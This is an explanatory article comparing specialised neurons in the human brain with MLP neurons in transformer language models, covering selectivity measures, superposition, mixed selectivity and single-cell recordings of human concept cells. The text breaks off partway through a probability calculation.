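# Whether the human brain is wired like artificial neural networks with specialised neurons

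## What counts as a neuron, and what makes one specialised

The human brain and the artificial neural networks behind today's language models both consist of many small units called neurons. In both, some neurons look specialised. Neuroscientists recording from patients have found cells that fire when the patient sees one particular person or place, and researchers studying language models have found units that become active for one recognisable feature of a text, such as a programming language. The resemblance suggests that brains and networks might organise information in a similar way. Whether they do depends on what the two kinds of neuron are and on what "specialised" means, because researchers use the word for several different findings.

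### A cortical cell and an MLP neuron

A cell in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, receives signals from thousands of other cells through contacts called synapses. Excitatory inputs raise the voltage across the cell's membrane and inhibitory inputs lower it. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the cell sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along its output fibre to other cells. Spikes look much alike, so researchers usually count them and report a firing rate, in spikes per second. The rates are often low. In *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex* (2009), Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson flashed natural scenes at anaesthetised ferrets and measured a median of 4.1 spikes per second. Rolls, in the review *Cortical coding* (2017), explains that cortical cells sit close to their threshold, which lets some of them react very quickly to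 an input but also makes them fire occasionally without one.

The artificial network in this comparison is the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can include information from "the dog" a few words earlier. The feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

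The neurons in question sit inside the feed-forward block. In the notation of Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, slightly simplified, the activation m of a single MLP neuron is

m = φ(w · h + b)

Here h is the token's vector as it enters the block, w is the neuron's list of weights, b is a constant and φ is a nonlinear function applied to the weighted sum. One common choice of φ leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. For example, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.2, the weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the activation is 0.3. If the third input rises from 0.5 to 1, the sum drops to −0.7 and the neuron outputs zero. The block then multiplies each neuron's activation by a second fixed vector and adds the results to the residual stream. The 32-layer model in *On the Analogy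 between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) has 14,336 MLP neurons in each layer, or 458,752 in all.

Many recent models use a gated variant. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) write its activation as a = σ(g) × u, where g and u are two different weighted sums of the same input and σ is again a nonlinearity. The activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the input patterns that produce the two signs are almost unrelated. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each gated neuron as two features, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents.

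A cortical cell and an MLP neuron both compute a weighted combination of many inputs, then let some totals through and hold others back. The cortical cell does this continuously, with spikes, while the MLP neuron produces one number per token and has no activity in between. Researchers who compare the two are comparing a firing rate with an activation, which leaves out a good deal of biology.

### Three meanings of "specialised"

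Researchers most often call a neuron specialised because of what it responds to. They record the neuron while presenting many inputs and look for a strong preference, the strength of which is called the neuron's selectivity. Neuroscience has relied on this method for about a century. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) credits it with several Nobel Prizes, but also cites newer experiments that cast doubt on whether a population needs selective neurons to represent things accurately.

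Selectivity is easy to overstate because, among hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will seem to prefer a concept such as Paris by luck. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for concept-selective MLP neurons as part of an audit of 17 language models in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* In a representative model, the chosen neurons separated their concept from other text by about 6 standard deviations on the examples used to choose them. The separation fell to about 2 on new examples, and for several concepts it was smaller than for made-up concepts.

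A neuron can also be specialised in the sense that an observer can decode a property of the input from its activity. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a separate classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activity of one or more neurons. The property a probe can decode may differ from what the neuron responds to most strongly. Rolls describes a cell in a monkey's temporal visual cortex tested with 20 faces. Identifying one face out of 20 takes about 4.3 bits of information. Half a second of the cell's spikes supplied 2.2 bits about its favourite face and 0.55 bits on average over the whole set. Part of that information came from faces that brought the cell's firing below its average, since unusually low firing also narrows down which face is on the screen.

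Researchers also test what fails without a neuron. They use ablation, which removes the neuron's contribution by fixing its activity at zero, at its average or at its value on some other input. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* reports ablating 5,228 neurons, 1.1% of the model's total, that its method had linked to grammatical categories. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the next predicted word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

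A large effect from removing a neuron does not by itself show that the neuron is specialised, because removing one that every task depends on would also have a large effect. Comparing the damage across tasks is a better test. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating neurons important for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Both experiments removed groups of neurons, so neither establishes that any single neuron is indispensable.

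These three properties do not always occur together. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that a successful probe shows that information is present, but not whether the network uses it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared several ways of ranking neurons and confirmed that the information neurons encode is not the same as the information the model uses. Strong selectivity does not guarantee influence either. When Wu and colleagues held one of the most concept-selective MLP neurons at a fixed value, the model's writing got worse and the concept did not appear. Adding a pattern spread across the whole residual stream did introduce the concept. For example, a "Paris" pattern steered a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower. This experiment tests only whether one neuron is enough to *produce*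 a concept, and the model might still need a neuron that fails the test.

### The grandmother cell

The "grandmother cell", the most extreme kind of specialised neuron, got its name from a joke. Around 1969 the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT about an imaginary surgeon, Akakhi Akakhievitch, who had found some 18,000 brain cells that responded only to a mother, whether in the flesh, in a photograph or in caricature. He removed them all from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy still understood what a mother was and could remember the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but not his own mother, who had cooked them. Akakhievitch then moved on to grandmother cells. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) reprints the story. It is more careful than its reputation, because the surgeon finds thousands of cells rather than one, and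 checks what they do by removing them.

Lettvin did not know that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed a similar idea in 1967. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that cells in the visual system respond to more complex patterns at later stages of processing. Konorski extended this sequence to single "gnostic" neurons for faces, hands, places or emotional expressions. He expected these neurons to gather in "gnostic fields", and predicted that damage to a field would leave a person unable to recognise one category of thing. A few years later, Gross and colleagues reported cells in monkeys that fired selectively to hands and to faces. Even the most selective face cells, though, usually also respond, more weakly, to a variety of other faces.

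Gross regards gnostic neurons and grandmother cells as virtually identical. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, disagrees, and complains that nobody ever settled what a grandmother cell was. It might stand for one's own grandmother or any grandmother, and it might respond to sight alone or also to a voice or a smell. An experiment that rules out one version therefore may not rule out the others. The argument revived when recordings from the human medial temporal lobe revealed concept cells, which fire for one person or place across different pictures and names.

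Barwich also explains why the idea seemed plausible. It combined the hypotheses that brain cells respond selectively, that specialised cells cluster in particular regions, and that signals converge stage by stage onto increasingly specialised cells. Comparing brains with transformers raises a similar mix of questions. People who ask whether the two are "wired" alike may want to know whether single neurons carry information in the same way, whether groups of neurons divide up the work in the same way, or whether the connections are alike, which is the only one of these questions that is literally about wiring.

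Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Two neurons can have the same responses but produce them through entirely different connections. A group of MLP neurons is defined by function alone, whereas a brain region is also defined by location. MLP neurons have no meaningful position within their layer, so an engineer can shuffle them, along with their weights, without changing the model's output.

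### Localist, sparse and dense codes

In a localist code, one neuron stands for one thing. In a distributed code, a pattern across many neurons stands for a thing, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns* distinguishes the two by how many things a given neuron responds to. The number of neurons that respond to a given thing doesn't matter, so a localist network can hold many copies of the same specialised neuron, such as Lettvin's hypothetical 18,000 mother cells.

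Distributed codes range from dense to sparse. In the densest, about half of the neurons are active for any one thing, while in a sparse code only a small share are. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, compare a localist code to a keyboard on which each key types one character. Such a code is easy to read, but it can represent only as many things as it has neurons. Ten on-off neurons can represent ten things in a localist code and up to 1,024 (2 to the power of 10) if every combination stands for a different thing. A code with exactly two of the ten neurons active at a time has 45 patterns. The advantage over a localist code grows with the number of neurons. With five active at a time, 100 neurons allow more than 75 million patterns, compared with 100 in a localist code.

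A small set of important neurons therefore doesn't prove that a network uses a localist code. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that roughly 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. Those neurons are a tiny fraction of the network, but each might also take part in other jobs. Recordings have a related weakness, because an experimenter can test only a limited set of inputs. A cell that fires for one picture out of a hundred might also have fired for something that wasn't tested.

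### Putting a number on selectivity

Because "selective" is a matter of degree, it helps to have a scale. A widely used one goes back to Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls. It starts from a quantity a, which is the neuron's mean response, squared, divided by the mean of its squared responses. Vinje and Gallant, in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision* (2000), rescaled it so that it runs from 0 to 1:

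S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

where n is the number of different inputs. S is known as lifetime sparseness, because it follows one neuron across many inputs. (Population sparseness does the reverse and looks at many neurons during a single input.) Here is the calculation for four imaginary neurons, each tested on ten words.

| Responses to the ten words | Mean, squared | Mean of squares | a | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
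| 10 to one word, 0 to the rest | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 10 to four words, 0 to the rest | 16 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10 to every word | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 to one word, 1 to the rest | 3.61 | 10.9 | 0.33 | 0.74 |

The neuron in the last row has a single favourite word, but slight background firing lowers its score from 1 to 0.74. Rolls reports the same effect in 14 cells from monkey temporal cortex, tested on 68 pictures. The average a was 0.65 with raw firing rates and 0.33 after subtracting each cell's spontaneous rate, which works out at S of about 0.36 and 0.68. A true grandmother cell would have had an a of 1/68, or 0.015, and an S of 1, and none of the cells came near that. But at least ten times as many cells in the area did not respond to any of the pictures, so the code across the whole population must be much sparser than these averages suggest.

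The score also depends on the inputs. Vinje and Gallant recorded 61 cells in the primary visual cortex of two macaques while the animals watched movies made from natural scenes. When the movie covered only the small patch of the visual field that drives a cell directly, S averaged 0.41. When the movie was four times as wide, the average rose to 0.62. Values of S taken from pictures of celebrities and from a web-text corpus are therefore not directly comparable, even though the formula is the same.

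The formula assumes that responses are never negative, but neurons in transformers can have negative activations. Suppose a gated MLP neuron has an activation of +1 for five words and −1 for the other five. Its mean is zero, so a is zero and S is 1.11, which is above the supposed maximum even though the neuron is equally active on every word. Scoring the positive and negative sides separately, following Shabalin and Piotrowski's split, avoids the problem.

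S also doesn't depend on what the words mean. A neuron that fires equally for "cat", "dog", "horse" and "cow" scores 0.67, and so does one that fires equally for "cat", "Tuesday", "sulphur" and "although". Interpretability researchers call the first neuron monosemantic because it responds to one coherent thing, and the second polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated things. One would expect polysemantic neurons in a network that packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons, an arrangement called superposition.

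A neuron can look specialised or not, depending on which of its responses someone inspects. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily an evaluator could tell one neuron's activating examples from another's, and compared MLP neurons with the features of transcoders, which are learned substitutes for MLP layers built to be easier to interpret. When the evaluator saw only the strongest activating examples, the neurons were about as easy to tell apart as the transcoder features. When the examples came from the full range of activation, the neurons were noticeably harder to tell apart than the features. Published work usually presents a specialised neuron through a list of its top ten examples, which can therefore make it look more specialised than it is.

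## Theory: why a network would dedicate neurons or share them

Dedicated and shared neurons have different drawbacks, many of which researchers can work out from theory. The arguments apply to any network of simple units, whether those are cells or numbers in a computer.

### Capacity and its price

With 100 on-off neurons, a localist code, which dedicates each neuron to one thing, has 100 patterns. A sparse code with five active neurons has about 75 million, and a dense code that uses every possible pattern has 2^100, or roughly 10^30. Dedicating a neuron to one thing looks wasteful by this count, which is valid only if the network represents one thing at a time and reads every pattern without error.

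Suppose two things are present together and the network switches on both of their patterns. In a localist code, two active neurons stand for exactly two things. In the sparse code, two patterns that don't overlap give ten active neurons, and 126 different pairs of five-neuron patterns would produce the same ten. If all 75 million patterns are in use, the activity doesn't show which pair is present. The dense code is even more ambiguous, because any two patterns combined usually look like the pattern for some third thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the densest codes make most sense for items that never occur together, such as reaching movements towards targets too far apart to touch at once.

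Dense codes are also harder to read. To detect one item, a downstream neuron needs one connection in the localist code and five in the sparse code. In the full dense code it needs all 100, because a single neuron in the wrong state turns one item into another. A network can reduce these problems by using only patterns that overlap very little, but it then loses much of the extra capacity.

### Three features in two neurons

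Elhage and colleagues trained small artificial networks to find out when sharing is worth the interference. Each network compresses a list of feature values, x, into a shorter list of neuron activations, h, and then tries to restore the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction. b is a list of constants, and ReLU is a nonlinearity that turns negative numbers into zero.

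The smallest interesting case of superposition has three features, A, B and C, in two neurons. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement places them 120 degrees apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives the directions as (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). To read a feature, the network multiplies h by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results. Each direction gives 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others. With b at zero, the readings are as follows.

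| Features present at full strength | Readings of A, B, C before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, all the interference is negative and ReLU removes it, so the network recovers A perfectly. When A and B are both present and equally strong, each halves the other's reading. If one is weaker, it can disappear. For example, if A is 1 and B is 0.4, the readings before ReLU are 0.8 and −0.1, and ReLU sets B's reading to zero.

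A more sophisticated decoder could do better when two features are active, because each mixture of at most two of the directions gives a unique point. It can't reliably recover three active features, because different mixtures can then give the same point. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by treating the features as red, green and blue. A dark red made of only one third red gives the same point as a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue.

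The nonlinearity is essential because without it, the network in the first row would output −0.5 for two absent features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares decoders for an even smaller case, with two features in one neuron. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly, whereas any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

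### Why rare features share

Sharing works in the example only when one feature is present at a time, so its benefit depends on how often features coincide. If each of the three features is independently present in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one. If each is present in half of inputs, that share rises to 57%.

In networks trained by Elhage and colleagues, how features were stored depended on how often they were present. Each network had two dimensions in which to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Features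 that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, where ReLU could remove the interference, and features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular ones.

Larger networks can represent far more features than they have neurons, as long as few features are active at once. For a simple readout of this kind, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that d suitably arranged neurons can handle every combination of up to roughly √d active features. For 10,000 neurons, that means on the order of 100 active features at a time, out of a much larger total.

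Real features are rarely independent, though. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied networks that compress records of which words occur in passages of internet text. Words that often appeared together got overlapping directions, so when both were present, each strengthened the signal for the other. Interference between related features can therefore be useful, which the picture of evenly spaced directions doesn't account for.

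### Why single neurons matter at all

Nothing so far gives an individual neuron a special role. Feature A lines up with the first neuron only because of how the example was drawn. Rotating all three directions by the same angle would leave every reading unchanged, but both neurons would then respond to A. The transformer's residual stream can be rotated in the same way, so there is little reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything.

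A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately removes that freedom, because the result depends on which directions line up with the neurons. For example, ReLU turns the values (1, −1) of two neurons into (1, 0). Rotating the point by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of directions a privileged basis. MLP neurons have one because of their nonlinearity, and the firing threshold of a cortical cell should have a similar effect. A feature that needs its own nonlinear step is easiest to process if it has a neuron to itself.

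A privileged basis makes dedicated neurons more likely but doesn't guarantee them. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute value of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When features were present at least 30% of the time, every neuron was monosemantic. At 10%, a few neurons handled more than one feature, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. At frequencies in between, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. These neurons would look monosemantic only at their strongest activations, much as Shabalin and Piotrowski found in full-sized language models.

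A polysemantic neuron is not necessarily evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation alone can make neurons polysemantic, even when there are no more features than neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose in networks that had enough neurons for every feature, and it still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

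### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists have a separate explanation for neurons that respond to several things. In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) note that training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled cells in the prefrontal cortex. If each cell could do only one job, the monkey would run out of cells after two or three tasks. Many of these cells have mixed selectivity, meaning their response depends on a combination of variables, such as a particular picture under a particular rule.

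Fusi and colleagues argue that such cells make information easier to use. For example, an animal might have to press a lever when it hears a sound or sees a light, but not both, a rule logicians call exclusive-or. Neuron a is active for the sound and neuron b for the light. A linear readout adds up weighted inputs and responds if the total exceeds a threshold.

| Sound (a) | Light (b) | Both (c) | Should press? | a + b − 2c |
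|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no | 0 |

No choice of weights for a and b alone works. The readout must stay silent when both are zero, so the threshold cannot be negative. Each weight must exceed the threshold, since either signal alone should trigger a press. The sum of the two weights then exceeds it too, so the animal wrongly presses when both signals are present. Adding a neuron whose activity is the sum of a and b doesn't help, because the readout can already add them. Adding neuron c, which is active only for the combination, solves the problem with the weights in the last column.

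The advantage of nonlinear mixing grows with the complexity of the task. Two variables that can each take k values produce k² possible situations. A population of cells that each track one variable can vary in at most 2k − 1 independent ways, while a population with nonlinear mixing can vary in k². For k = 10, that is 19 compared with 100. The number of different rules a linear readout can learn grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the population can vary.

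It is less clear how much this proves about real neurons. Something has to compute c, but in the example a single thresholded neuron could do it from a and b. The argument therefore shows that combined signals must exist somewhere before the readout, which is compatible with a brain that has plenty of single-variable cells elsewhere. Fusi and colleagues also acknowledge that extra dimensions can mislead a readout that learns from a few noisy examples, in which case a simpler representation generalises better. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* gives another argument for mixing, which doesn't rely on a linear readout: mixed codes can represent information more reliably and efficiently when neurons are noisy.

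Writers on interpretability often equate mixed selectivity with polysemanticity or superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes it as neuroscientists' usual name for polysemanticity, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats the two as parallel concepts. The arithmetic above suggests more caution about equating mixed selectivity with superposition. Superposition represents many features with fewer neurons, and the resulting interference is usually a drawback. Mixed selectivity can do the opposite, spreading two variables over three neurons in order to capture the interaction between them.

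A mixed neuron can be highly specialised. Neuron c responds to one situation out of four, which gives it the maximum selectivity score of 1. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports cells like this in animals that had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to choose between left and right. Some cells combined memory and vision but were active for only one type of trial, so they were specialised for that type.

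### Sparse coding and the cost of activity

A brain also uses energy for every spike. Horace Barlow proposed in 1972 that sensory systems represent the world as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. Bruno Olshausen and David Field expressed the idea mathematically in 1996. Their program described small patches of natural photographs as sums of learned patterns, with one penalty for inaccurate reconstruction and another for using many patterns. The patterns it learned were small, oriented edges, similar to those that drive cells in the primary visual cortex. Favouring accurate, sparse descriptions was enough to produce recognisable specialisation, although each edge detector still helped describe many images.

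A code that uses fewer spikes needs more cells. To distinguish 75 million things, a dense code needs 27 neurons, with about half of them active at a time. A code with five active neurons needs 100, and a localist code, with one active neuron, needs 75 million. Which code uses the least energy depends on how much energy a spike takes compared with keeping a cell alive.

How energy use rises with activity also affects whether a feature gets its own neuron. Suppose one neuron represents a feature with an activity of 1, or four neurons share it with an activity of 0.5 each. Both patterns have the same length as vectors, so a linear readout can recover the feature equally well. If energy use is proportional to activity, one neuron uses 1 unit and four use 2. If it rises with the square of activity, both options use 1 unit. Elhage and colleagues note that energy use that rises linearly or more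 slowly with activity should therefore push biological neurons towards sparse codes in which features align with individual neurons.

An ordinary transformer saves no computation by keeping neurons silent, since the computer does the same arithmetic for a neuron at zero as for a highly active one. Its number of neurons is limited, however, and sharing lets the same neurons represent more features. Elhage and colleagues expect less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks for each token. Barez and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 among the models with this design. Based on these resource limits alone, one would expect more dedicated neurons in brains than in standard transformers.

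### The localist case and the distributed reply

Some psychologists think the brain uses a fully localist code. Jeffrey Bowers revived the idea of the grandmother cell in 2009, and Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, quotes Bowers's definition of a localist code, which also requires that an observer can interpret a single unit's output on its own. Roy argues mainly that such a code is efficient, because once a single cell has summarised a complicated pattern, other parts of the brain can use the result without interpreting the pattern again.

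A downstream neuron can read a five-neuron pattern by adding five inputs, and if the patterns don't overlap, this is as accurate as reading one dedicated cell. More generally, Elhage and colleagues point out that codes with perpendicular feature directions are equivalent for a linear readout, however many neurons take part. Dedicated cells do have an advantage when patterns overlap or when a feature needs nonlinear processing. But they are fragile unless the network keeps spare copies, and with ten copies of each cell, a 100-neuron localist code could represent only ten things.

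David Plaut and James McClelland replied to Bowers from the tradition of parallel distributed processing, which explains thought through overlapping patterns of activity. A central argument for this approach is that overlap helps a network generalise to new but related inputs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also doubt that a network with one neuron per concept would handle such inputs well. Suppose the patterns for "robin" and "canary" each have five active neurons and share four. The network learns that robins lay eggs by strengthening the connection from each active neuron to an "egg" output by 0.2. The output for a robin rises from zero to 1, and the output for a canary rises to 0.8 without further learning. With one dedicated neuron per bird, the canary's output would stay at zero.

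Overlap transfers mistakes just as easily. If the network learns that robins have red breasts, it will mostly apply this to canaries too. A localist network can also generalise if its robin and canary cells both connect to a "bird" cell that stores the shared facts. Roy would count that cell as a grandmother cell too, because he includes cells for whole categories such as animals or houses. This makes the theory easier to defend but weaker, since a cell that responds to thousands of different animals is very different from the single-person cells in Lettvin's joke.

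Calvo Tapia, Tyukin and Makarov (2019), in *Universal principles justify the existence of concept cells*, argue that extreme selectivity could arise almost automatically. Their model neurons begin with random weights. Each time a stimulus makes a neuron fire, a learning rule turns the neuron's weights towards that stimulus. At most 37% of the neurons respond to exactly one stimulus before learning, but almost all do afterwards, provided each has more than about 10 to 20 inputs. This happens because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a neuron aligned with one stimulus barely reacts to the rest.

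The argument is weak because it treats stimuli as random. Two faces resemble each other far more than two random lists of numbers do, so similar stimuli would still drive the same neuron. The same geometry also supports the opposite conclusion, since Elhage and colleagues use it to explain how a network can pack many features into shared neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions.

### What theory predicts

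Together, the models predict dedicated neurons for features that are common, important and often present alongside others, and shared neurons for rare features. They also predict more dedicated neurons where activity uses a lot of energy, and neurons that respond to combinations of variables wherever a task depends on how those variables interact.

To predict whether a particular brain or transformer will dedicate neurons or share them, one would need to know how many features it represents and how often each occurs. Elhage and colleagues controlled both in their toy networks, but they list estimating them in real models as an open problem. Training also doesn't always find the best arrangement, so for one set of very small networks they trained 1,000 copies at each setting and kept the one with the lowest error.

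The theory allows different accounts of concept cells, such as those that respond to a particular actor. Any one actor comes up rarely in a person's life, so the capacity argument predicts that shared neurons represent the actor, while the energy argument allows for a small dedicated group.

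## Recordings of human cells with pictures and names

To find out whether concept cells are shared or dedicated, researchers can record single cells in living people, but only in patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

### How researchers record a single human cell

Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can sometimes help by removing the tissue where the seizures start, but they have to locate it first. If scans and scalp recordings don't locate it clearly, they insert thin probes into the brain and monitor the patient for several days or a couple of weeks. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, describe a bundle of nine fine wires, each about 40 micrometres wide, that runs through such a probe and sticks out a few millimetres beyond its tip, close enough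 to individual cells to pick up their spikes. Doctors choose the sites on medical grounds alone. Many probes reach the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and that people need to form new memories.

A wire usually picks up spikes from several cells. Spikes from different cells have slightly different shapes, so software can group them by shape, which is called spike sorting. In one 16-minute recording, Rey's team detected 17,439 spikes on a single wire. One group, with 4% of the spikes, responded to a picture of Vladimir Putin. Another, with only 1%, responded to the Taj Mahal, and that response was visible only after the software had separated the groups. When the software can't separate the cells, researchers report a "multi-unit", which may combine several of them. *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, the supplement to a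 2005 paper discussed below, describes a wire that recorded one cell that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston and another that responded to the basketball player Kobe Bryant. Without good sorting, they would have looked like one cell that responded to both.

The experiment starts with a screening session of about half an hour. The patient looks at roughly 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and sometimes relatives. Each picture appears six times, for one second each time, and the patient presses a key to show whether there is a person in it. Researchers analyse the recording within hours and build the main experiment around the pictures that made a cell respond.

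This procedure doesn't give a random sample of cells. A wire can't detect cells that stay silent throughout the session, and they may be the majority. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues note in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006) that 120 to 140 cells may lie within range of an electrode in the hippocampus, but researchers typically identify only one to five of them. The choice of pictures introduces another bias, because cells respond more often to things that matter to the patient. Relatives, the patients themselves and the researchers running the experiment are the most likely to trigger a response, followed by celebrities and then strangers. One cell responded to Prince William and Kate Middleton four weeks before their wedding, when the couple were receiving heavy news coverage.

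### From pictures to names

Most research on concept cells follows from an experiment that Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues reported in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). They wanted to know whether a cell that responds to one photograph of a person also responds to very different photographs of the same person. They recorded 993 units in eight patients, of which 343 were single cells and the rest multi-units. A unit counted as responding to a picture if it fired at least two spikes and its activity exceeded its resting level by five standard deviations. Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responded to an average of only 2.8% of the pictures.

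After the screening session, the patients saw three to eight new views of each person or thing that had triggered a response. The researchers then scored each unit by the probability that a randomly chosen picture of, say, Aniston triggered more spikes than a randomly chosen picture of something else. A score of 0.5 means no separation between the two, and 1 means perfect separation. A unit counted as invariant if its score was higher than the scores for 99 random groups of pictures. Fifty-one units passed, with a median score of 0.94. Of these, 38 responded to particular people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to foods.

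The most famous of these cells was in the hippocampus. It responded to all seven pictures of Aniston on her own and had a score of 1. It was almost silent at rest but fired about five spikes within 300 milliseconds when one of these pictures appeared. It did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. In another patient, a cell responded to photographs of Halle Berry, including some of her dressed as Catwoman, to a drawing of her and to her written name, but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. Only eight of the 132 responsive units responded both to an individual and to the matching name, although the researchers did not test names in every session.

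*Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (Quian Quiroga et al., 2009) added names spoken by a computer and found cells that responded to the same person's picture, written name and spoken name. Such responses can develop within a day or two. National Geographic's *The Legend of Grandmother Cells Continues* reported that some cells responded to the scientists, whom the patients had just met.

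These early experiments showed each picture only six times, too few to tell whether a cell responds equally to different pictures of a person. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, therefore presented three pictures, the written name and the spoken name of each person 30 times. They recorded 450 units in six patients, and 35 responded. Some responded to more than one person, which gave 47 pairings of a unit with a person. The response was consistent across pictures in 36 pairings (77%). The written name triggered a response in 38% of pairings and the spoken name in 45%. In 28%, the unit responded consistently across pictures and also to both forms of the name.

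The responses to pictures were close to all-or-nothing. A decoder could identify the picture on the screen from the number of spikes for only seven of the 35 units. An MLP neuron's activation, by contrast, can vary continuously. Names and pictures were easier to tell apart, mainly because responses to names often started later. The all-or-nothing result should be treated with some caution, because a decoder that fails with 30 noisy trials per picture might succeed with more.

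The largest of these samples comes from Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*. They recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients, who learned an illustrated story built around 6 to 12 pictures that had triggered responses during screening. Of these units, 314 responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those (27%) also responded to the written name. The share was 43% in the amygdala, 32% in the hippocampus and 12% in the nearby parahippocampal cortex. In the 2020 experiment, responses to names were more common in the hippocampus than in the amygdala, so the regional pattern isn't settled.

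Niediek and colleagues use the term "concept cell" only for the 86 units that responded to the name as well as the picture. When patients retold the story from memory, the concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala became more active in the seconds before the matching picture reappeared on the screen. They also became active together during deep sleep that night, but not in the order of the story.

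Concept cells can respond to smells as well as sights and sounds. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a cell in the amygdala that responded to the smell of banana, a picture of a banana and the written word "banana". Some artificial networks trained on pictures and text also have units that respond to a person's face and name.

### Why "one cell, one concept" does not follow

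A cell that responds to Aniston and to none of the other people in a session resembles Lettvin's grandmother cell, but it may also respond to something that wasn't shown, because 100 pictures cover very little of what a person can recognise.

Suppose a patient knows 10,000 concepts and a cell responds to a random 50 of them (0.5%). The cell then has a 99.5% chance of not responding to a given picture. For 100 pictures of different things, the probabilities are as follows.

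| Pictures the cell responds to | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.995^100 | 61% |
| Exactly one | 100 × 0.005 × 0.995^99 | 30% |
| Two or more | the remainder | 9% |

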